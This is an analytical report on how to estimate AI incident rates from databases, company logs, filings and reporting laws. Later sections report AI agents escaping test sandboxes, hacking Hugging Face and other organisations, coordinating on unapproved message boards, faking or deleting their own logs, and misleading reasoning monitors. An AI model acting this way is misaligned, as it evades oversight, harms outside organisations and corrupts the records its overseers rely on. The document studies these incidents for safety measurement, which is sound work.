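Dividing the incident count by exposure helps distinguish a system that has become more dangerous from one that more people are using. Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to begin with a four-part question, which they call SORT, that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. In the self-harm case, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The subject and opportunity together define the exposure.

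Mengesha and colleagues then look for evidence, preferring a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. If there is none, they combine partial sources, and if those are lacking, they ask experts for a plausible range. They give no estimate if that range spans more than a factor of 100. The nuclear model's base case, with its 350-fold interval, would be too uncertain by this standard.

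Nobody publishes the number of chatbot conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from related quantities that can be measured. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them American. To extend the count to all chatbots, they used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from around 75% to 60%. This gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

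The next proxy comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

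Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how often the chatbot responded badly in these conversations. From OpenAI's test results, they inferred a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. By this estimate, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, an increase of 1.7 times, while relevant conversations tripled. Harm per relevant conversation therefore fell to 1.7 ÷ 3 of its 2024 level. They give this as 0.55 but print the fraction upside down.

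Most of the proxies have little effect on that last figure. The 0.15% and the 18% appear in both the harm and the exposure, so they cancel when harm is divided by exposure. The user numbers affect the result only by determining how much of the year's use fell under each model. The figure therefore depends mainly on the assumed share of bad responses, which falls from 60% in 2024 to an average of 33% in 2025.

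Those shares are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The true share in ordinary use was probably well below 60%, which would make both the 2.4 million and the 4 million too high.

The downward trend could still be right if failures fell by the same proportion in ordinary use as in the tests. This apparently happened with the October update. The failure rate in OpenAI's automated test dropped from 23% to 9%, a fall of about 61%, and OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real use. The evidence is less consistent for the whole change from GPT-4o to the October model. The assumed shares imply 87% fewer bad responses, but clinicians who compared the two models on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer. If the clinicians' figure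 applied from August onwards, harm per conversation would still have fallen in 2025, but only to about 0.7 of its 2024 level rather than 0.55, and the total would be about 5 million harmful conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues also set rough margins of error. Each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, so the 4 million could be anything from 2 to 8 million, and each exposure estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. A simulation with these margins put 59% of the weight on use having grown while harm per conversation fell and 10% on harm per conversation having risen, and left 32% unclassified. The percentages depend partly on the researchers' judgement, which they used to set the margins.

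This is also one of the easier cases, because a company published a relevant figure. For most kinds of AI harm, Mengesha and colleagues found no public data on use. Exposure to deliberate harm is especially hard to measure, since attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams. Deliberate harm makes up about half of the AIID's incidents, according to MIT's classifier, so a large part of the database has no usable measure of exposure.

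### Miles driven

Driverless cars have a much better record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

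The crash count is reliable, as is the mileage. Federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag inflates. Human drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The institute's study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and crashes serious enough for a police report. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher.

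Even the risk per mile varies by city. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, more than a threefold difference. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

Even when the mileage is known exactly, a rate based on few events is imprecise. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate that rate to within about 15%, but only about three serious ones. A count of three is compatible with an underlying average anywhere from 0.6 to 9, a 14-fold range.

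The rate also depends on which crashes count. Mengesha and colleagues, who included property damage and covered the whole American industry, estimated 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The 2025 figure is eight times Waymo's rate for injuries, and much of the difference must come from minor bumps. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

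The industry's total mileage is less certain than Waymo's. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for 2025 by scaling up Waymo's miles, using the average of the company's share of industry miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 incidents per million miles with the share of miles alone, and about 7.5 with the share of crash reports alone. The share of crash reports is an odd choice, because the number of crashes then affects the mileage it is divided by. But both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that driving became safer per mile holds with either share.

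### Exposure to catastrophe

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe would need a unit of exposure, like miles driven in road safety, and there are at least three candidates. Calendar years are the simplest. There has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If the risk were the same every year, that record would rule out only annual probabilities above about 53%, at 95% confidence. For a mistaken nuclear launch, the 37 years without one lowered the same limit to 8%.

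But people used AI far more in the fourth year than in the first. Measuring use in agent-hours, the total time that AI agents spend running, would allow for this growth. If that total doubled every year, the coming year would contain slightly more agent-hours than the previous four combined, and the same quiet record would rule out only probabilities above about 96% for that year.

Agent-hours also vary far more than miles do. An agent tidying a spreadsheet for an hour has little opportunity to cause a disaster, while one with access to a power company's controls may have a great deal. A thousand copies of one model running for an hour share the same faults, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

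Counting only the use of systems able to cause a catastrophe comes closest to the definition of exposure as use in which harm could have occurred. But it is hard to decide which systems qualify. Someone who believes that several current models could already cause a catastrophe can take some reassurance from four years without one, while someone who believes that no system so far could have done so must put past exposure at zero. On the second view, those four years provide no evidence about the first system that can.

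Nuclear analysts do not have this disagreement, because armed missiles were ready to launch throughout the period they studied. For AI, an analyst would have to judge what each system could do, and how, before counting anything. Argument-driven estimates already rely on that kind of reasoning.

### A system that changes within the year

Whatever the unit, a past incident rate is a guide to the future rate only while the system stays fairly stable, and AI systems change much faster than missile warning systems do.

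METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, provides one measure of the change. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person would need for a task. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run by itself. Most of the tasks involve software.

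In January, METR (2026) noted that its original data had shown the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growing a little more than threefold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

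Individual time horizon measurements are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with horizons of about five and 12 hours. The 95% interval for the second ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

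A more serious objection is that tidy test tasks are easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. It also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. A tenfold yearly increase is therefore probably too high an estimate for everyday work, but even a threefold increase would mean that this year's agents take on jobs that last year's could not finish.

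Longer tasks need not mean a higher rate of harm. In the self-harm case, newer models seem to have responded better. The assumed share of bad responses was 60% until July 2025 and 8% by October. The 2025 average of 33% therefore did not describe any model that people used, and an estimate for 2026 based on it would have started at about four times the latest figure.

Counting over a shorter period can avoid mixing different systems, but it leaves fewer events. The AIID has 11 entries on agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse from May through July 2026. Even if each had a separate cause, the underlying three-month average could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 20. A full year at the same pace would produce 44 entries and a proportionally narrower range of 32 to 59, but on METR's trend the models in use at the end of that year would have ten times the time horizon of those at the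 start.

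## Which incidents reach the public databases

The AIID's 11 entries on agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse cover only events that somebody noticed, wrote about and submitted. To estimate how many such events happened, an analyst has to divide the count by the recording probability, the chance that such an event enters the record. This probability was close to 100% for American missile alarms, but for AI incidents it is unknown and differs greatly between kinds of event.

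### Six filters

An event has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. First, someone has to detect the harm, which is difficult for an applicant who sees only one refusal. Second, someone has to attribute it to AI rather than to a clerk or the lender's policy. Third, a record of the harm has to exist and survive. Fourth, someone who has seen it has to disclose it, perhaps to a journalist or a court. Fifth, the database has to pick up the resulting report. Sixth, the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

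Modest losses at each filter add up to a large total loss. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 harmful events happen and 80% of those reaching each filter pass it. People detect 800 of the events and attribute 640 to AI. Records survive for 512, someone discloses 410, the database picks up 328, and 262 fit its definition. Nearly three-quarters of the events are then missing.

Differences between kinds of events multiply in the same way. If a fatal crash has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a biased credit decision has a 60% chance, their chances of being recorded are 53% and 5%. The database would then hold 11 crashes for every credit decision even if the two were equally common. Small errors in the assumptions also multiply. An analyst who assumed 70% per filter for the credit decision would put its chance of being recorded at 12% instead of 5%, and would underestimate the number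 of biased decisions by 60%.

Mengesha and colleagues expect an event to be most likely to reach the databases if it is sudden, dramatic and unmistakably caused by AI, and if its victims speak English and have the means to complain. Their examples are a chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and a driverless car in a fatal collision that a regulator investigates. They think algorithmic bias that surfaces through lawsuits or academic surveys has a moderate chance, as do terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet. They give slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote communities a low chance, as in the credit-scoring example, where the lender eventually replaces the model and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

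Many of the failures most relevant to catastrophe probably also have a low chance of reaching a public database. If an agent exceeds its permissions inside a company and an engineer stops it, no customer complains and the company has little reason to publicise the event. The record of the event may also be deleted. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites tests in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also without being asked when deleting them raised their reward.

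### A few people's reading

Which incidents reach the databases also depends heavily on who submits them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. Seven submitters, counting all anonymous contributors as one, had supplied more than 70% of them. Four named people had supplied about half, and Daniel Atherton alone 149.

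Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most active submitters to the AIID are its current or former editors. One of these submitters told them about searching for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. They also found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspect that this cluster partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

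Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of the 905 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, or 47%, concerned the United States alone. Britain had 59 and India 21. India has about 20 times as many people, so Britain had roughly 60 times as many entries per person. Heavier use of AI in Britain might explain some of that gap, but differences in press coverage must explain much of it. The eight websites that supplied the most reports to the AIID were all American or British, led by the *Guardian* with 143. Richards and colleagues add that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the press, almost all from English-language articles.

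Agarwal and Nene's counts are about two and a half years old, and the AIID's editors have since searched more widely, as they did in Kosovo. This makes the database more complete, but it also means that the probability that an incident is recorded changes from year to year.

### What companies tell investors

Companies know about failures that journalists never hear about, so their own reports could in principle fill some of the gaps. Companies listed in the United States must file reports telling investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often publicly known AI incidents appear in these filings.

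The researchers started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or unnamed culprits such as "scammers". They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
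|---|---|---|
| A description that identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The search probably missed little. Chincholikar and Chawla read the filings in full for 40 incidents in the last two rows and found no specific disclosure they had overlooked. The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large losses or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business. An incident can harm someone badly without mattering much to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, so the low rate of disclosure is not evidence that companies broke the law.

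Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a looser test in *Whose Risks Count?* and got a much higher figure. They combined incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the AIM, matched 1,901 of them to company filings, and asked only whether a filing named the same type of risk, such as a loss of privacy. About half did. But a company can warn that its chatbot might produce harmful content without mentioning that it has already done so. The companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a review of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers and users report too little.

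Both studies began with incidents that were already public, so neither 1.3% nor 1.7% is the chance that a company will disclose any given incident in its filings. For a failure that only the company knows about, the chance is probably lower than either figure, because no news story or lawsuit forces the company to disclose it.

### Entries that inflate the count

Other errors make the incident counts too high. Because of the AIM's four-day window, the first report of a crash, a lawsuit six months later and the verdict can be counted as three incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared records up to 45 days apart, and told their language model to keep two records separate when it was unsure, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. They also dropped AIM reports that described no actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents across all three databases in September 2026, fewer than the 9,218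 that the AIM alone had listed in the spring.

The AIM also includes stories that describe a pattern instead of an event. Excluding these stories and duplicates reduced its 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 to three separate cases.

For some entries, nobody has established that AI caused the harm. Doing so requires knowing what would have happened without the system, which Paeth and colleagues warn is sometimes impossible. An operator may have kept too few logs or lost them, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

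Incident 597 in the AIID concerns fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school in 2023. It led to a police investigation, calls for new laws and news coverage abroad. Some students and staff reported seeing the images in private group chats, but investigators had recovered none, according to Richards and colleagues. These reports may well be right, but without the images nobody could confirm how they were made. A company's role in an incident can also be unclear. In 22 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched, the company had only hosted somebody else's material or had no evident part in the harm, and in some of these it was the victim.

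An analyst therefore needs two corrections that pull in opposite directions:

events = entries × share that are separate, genuine cases ÷ recording probability

The genuine share of the AIM's self-harm entries is 3 in 77, or about 4%. If the recording probability were also 4%, the two errors would cancel and the raw count of 77 would be right by luck. If it were 1%, the true number would be 300. The raw count is too high when the genuine share is below the recording probability and too low when it is above. The analyst usually doesn't know either figure.

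### Rising counts and steady harm

Growing press interest can increase the number of recorded incidents even when the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events every year, and the share recorded doubles each year as more journalists cover the subject, from 2% to 4% to 8%. The database would gain 20 entries in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third.

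Late additions distort the latest year in the other direction. The AIID's editors keep adding older cases, so the most recent year's count will often be higher after another year of searching. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the totals for past years change for this reason.

A constant bias does less damage, because it cancels when an analyst compares two years. If the recording probability is 2% in both, a rise from 20 entries to 40 means that harm has doubled, and the analyst doesn't need to know the 2% figure. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare trends. The number of entries would still understate the number of events by a factor of 50, which matters to anyone who wants to estimate a probability and not just a trend.

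Even a trend can mislead if the mix of events changes. Suppose databases record half of all public chatbot failures but only 4% of agent failures inside companies. In a year with 100 of each, they would gain 54 entries. If the next year had 50 chatbot failures and 150 agent failures, they would gain 31. The count would fall by 43% even though neither the total number of failures nor the recording probability for each kind had changed. Something like this could happen as companies hand more work to agents.

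Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compares rates of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for those who had served in the war and 0.38 for those who had not, a ratio of 1.5. The study estimated that under-reporting was worse among those who had served. Correcting for under-reporting raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio to about 1.7.

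### Estimating what every list missed

That correction used capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many cases several incomplete lists have all missed. The name comes from counting wild animals. A biologist nets some fish from a lake, marks them, puts them back and later nets a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake.

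Incident databases can take the place of the nets. Suppose database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 are in both. A has therefore caught 60 of B's 200, or 30%. If it has also caught 30% of all incidents, then

total = entries in A × entries in B ÷ entries in both = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two databases hold 440 different incidents between them, so both have missed about 560.

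The calculation assumes that an incident in B is no more likely than any other to be in A. Real AI databases break this assumption because they draw on the same news reports. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the AIM probably share many sources, and Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's incidents.

In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 events receive wide coverage, 300 receive a brief mention, and 600 never reach the press.

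| Press coverage | Events | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Brief | 300 | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| None | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 110 | 78 |

Within each row, an event's inclusion in one database is independent of its inclusion in the other. A includes 90% of the widely covered events and B includes 80%, so 72% appear in both. But applying the formula to the totals gives 150 × 110 ÷ 78, or about 212 events, when there were actually 1,000. Widely covered events tend to appear in both databases, which increases the overlap and so lowers the formula's estimate.

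An analyst could reduce the error by applying the formula to each row separately. This would give 100 widely covered events and 300 briefly covered ones, the correct totals for events that reached the press. The estimate would still omit the 600 events that the press never covered, which no comparison of two news-based lists can recover.

Theodoro tested the method on the actions of AI agents, which can be counted. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger recorded the true number of actions. The logs passed through two relays, and Theodoro shut both down together partway through each run, so the logs lost entries at the same time. With those logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which did not depend on the relays, raised that to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because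 of data problems. If all of those count as failures, the method with the added record succeeded in 269 of 300 runs.

For AI incidents, the equivalent of the final-state record would be a list compiled without using the press, such as insurance claims or the reports that some laws now require. Existing studies of company filings can't provide such a list because they searched for incidents already in the databases, so they could not find any that the databases had missed.

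Even with a better second list, an analyst might not notice that the method had failed. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss of log entries by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Theodoro concludes that analysts have to check how the records came about, because they can't detect the failure from the estimate alone.

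Matching the lists is another source of error. If the analyst in the first example missed 20 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because their titles and dates differed between the databases, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Such mistakes matter more when the numbers are small. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six AIID entries about individual people and three distinct cases in the AIM. The formula would give a total of six if all three AIM cases were also among those six AIID entries, 18 if only one was, and no estimate if none were.

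### Near misses that harmed nobody

A nuclear-style calculation needs near misses, most of which are harder to find than harms. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents went unrecorded. Its data include only incidents with at least one death, so neither the data nor the estimate covers a boat that almost sank but brought everyone ashore.

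Some AI near misses have outside witnesses. For example, the AIID has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which anyone at the junction could have seen. If two databases each recorded a reasonable share of such near misses, an analyst could estimate how many were in neither. The analyst would have to treat crashes separately, because they are much more likely to make the news.

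When an agent tries to copy confidential files and an internal monitor blocks it, there may be no victim and no outside witness. Unless someone at the company talks, the incident's chance of entering a news-based database is close to zero. Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the probability of recording can't correct for missing ones if that probability is zero. Comparing two databases doesn't help if both miss every such incident, because there is no overlap from which to estimate the total.

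The method could still work with records of what systems do rather than the harm that follows. In Theodoro's recorded sessions, about 40% of the agents' actions left no trace in the final state, often because a later action had undone or overwritten them. The logs recorded these actions too, so the estimate could include them. For most AI agents, only the companies that build or run them have such logs.

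## Company logs and legally required reports

AI companies can record what their agents do whether or not anyone complains or a journalist finds out. Their logs therefore resemble the American military's warning records more closely than a news-based database does. The logs also include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so an analyst could use them to measure exposure. But someone has to search the logs to count the incidents, and in 2026 two leading companies discovered serious incidents in their own logs weeks or months after they happened.

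### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company detected and stopped the attack without outside help. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models got out of their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

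OpenAI received a warning almost three weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue. Like the American missile alarms, the alert was on record whether or not it became public, but nobody outside the company could have counted it.

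The reported size of the incident also grew once outsiders examined it. Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's investigation found that about 700 had, and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on the board. A Reuters report republished by Calcalist says the agents also compromised accounts at four other companies. An analyst could count the incident as one breach, five affected companies or about 700 attackers.

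Even the investigators saw only part of the record. Redwood Research, which worked with METR, explains that nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unapproved message boards since May. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so even a complete set might not have been accurate.

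### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Two of those organisations had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Without Anthropic's logs, those two cases might never have been recorded. The logs already held the evidence, but Anthropic began searching them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

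According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), that first search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. The search left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. When Anthropic checked these in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

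This is much better evidence than a news database because it includes a denominator, but the right denominator is hard to choose. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The fourth incident adds a seventh run, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which is almost 3,000 times lower for nearly the same set of events. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from sessions in which Claude had no reason to attack anyone or no way to reach an outside system. The right denominator is the number of hacking tests that were accidentally connected to the internet, and neither total measures that.

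The seven runs were not independent. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and each time a misconfiguration left the internet connection open. Four of the runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same target. An analyst might reasonably count all seven runs as a single failure.

Finding four known cases again is a useful but weak check on how many similar incidents the wider search missed. If the search had only a 47% chance of catching each incident, it would still have caught all four about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result therefore doesn't rule out a chance as low as 47%, which would mean that the search missed roughly as many incidents as it found. Even that estimate may be too favourable, since the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

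A model's behaviour may also make some incidents harder to catch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident that concerned the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning misled the monitor. Anthropic also has monitors that block actions as they happen, and reports that these catch such behaviour reliably. But if a company relied on monitors that review reasoning afterwards, its count could be least complete for the most serious incidents.

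### Tens of thousands of episodes

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating far more cases. Unnamed sources described tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

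The total combines very different events, including models bypassing restrictions, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, creating message boards and trying to avoid monitors. It counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some episodes happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. The American warning system's count of 999 low-level alarms would have meant little if it had included an unknown number of exercises.

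Removing every test from the total would also remove the Hugging Face breach, which began as a test and which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe incident the company had seen. It would be more useful to separate episodes that stayed inside a test environment from those that reached a real system, and to list failed attempts separately. Mills does not give this breakdown, so the report cannot supply *N*, the number of near misses in the nuclear formula.

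It doesn't give a rate either. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so, as Mills points out, a small percentage of misbehaviour can produce a very large number of episodes. But some episodes came from ordinary use, so dividing the total by the number of tests would mix two kinds of exposure.

### Rates from tests built to provoke misbehaviour

Companies do publish some rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Mills quotes one from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic had designed these runs so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. The figure is therefore the conditional probability that the model attempts an escape when the task requires one.

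To apply the system card's 1.5% to ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how often ordinary tasks put a model in the same position as the test did. If one task in 10,000 does, and the model behaves as it did in the test, it would try to escape in 1.5 of every million ordinary tasks. If one task in 100 does, the same 1.5% implies 150 attempts per million.

Other published rates show how much the setting matters.

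| Setting | Model | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a real incident, with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action | About 80% |
| The same copy | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Severely harmful action | About 30% |
| Tasks that require leaving the sandbox | Claude Opus 5.5 | Attempt to leave | 1.5% |
| Training episodes | Claude Mythos Preview | Attempt to get round network limits | About 0.05% |
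| Hacking tests searched in July | Several Claude models | Access to a real organisation's systems | About 0.004% |

The rates differ by a factor of nearly 20,000. Differences between the models explain some of this range, as the first two rows show, but the situation probably explains much more. None of the five rows describes a customer using a released product. The training figures come from *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of an earlier system card. *Section 4a* also reports that attempts succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

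Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. OpenAI took a similar view of an incident during outside testing; in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a spokesperson says the test had reduced safeguards and conditions that "do not reflect ordinary use". These differences are a good reason not to apply incident rates from tests to customers, but a weaker reason to leave tests out of an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since companies test their most capable models before releasing them, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and the tests have already harmed outsiders.

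Comparing one system card with the next is also difficult, because the tests change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions make the tests more informative about the new model, but they could raise the measured rate of misbehaviour even if the model behaved better than its predecessor.

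### What the law requires

Legally required reports could in principle give outsiders a record that doesn't depend on publicity or on a company's willingness to disclose incidents. The main laws differ in whom they cover and how much they let the public see.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline and recipient | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports | Applies since August 2025 |
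| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, report serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and some other cases, to national regulators | No routine publication of reports | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, to the Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Applies since January 2026 |
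| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models report safety incidents | 72 hours, to the state | A yearly report from a new state office | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the European and Californian definitions of a reportable incident. The EU definition covers serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. All four categories require harm to have happened, though fundamental rights are a partial exception. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury.

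Only one reporting trigger in California's law requires no confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour. Of the law's triggers, this is the closest to a near miss. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

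At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's catastrophic level, which Gomez and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It also notified the EU. The public learned of the breach from the two companies.

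California's record could therefore contain no reports even after a year of serious near misses. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the state's first yearly summary showed no reports, an analyst would have to decide whether nothing had happened, nothing had met the definition, or somebody had failed to report.

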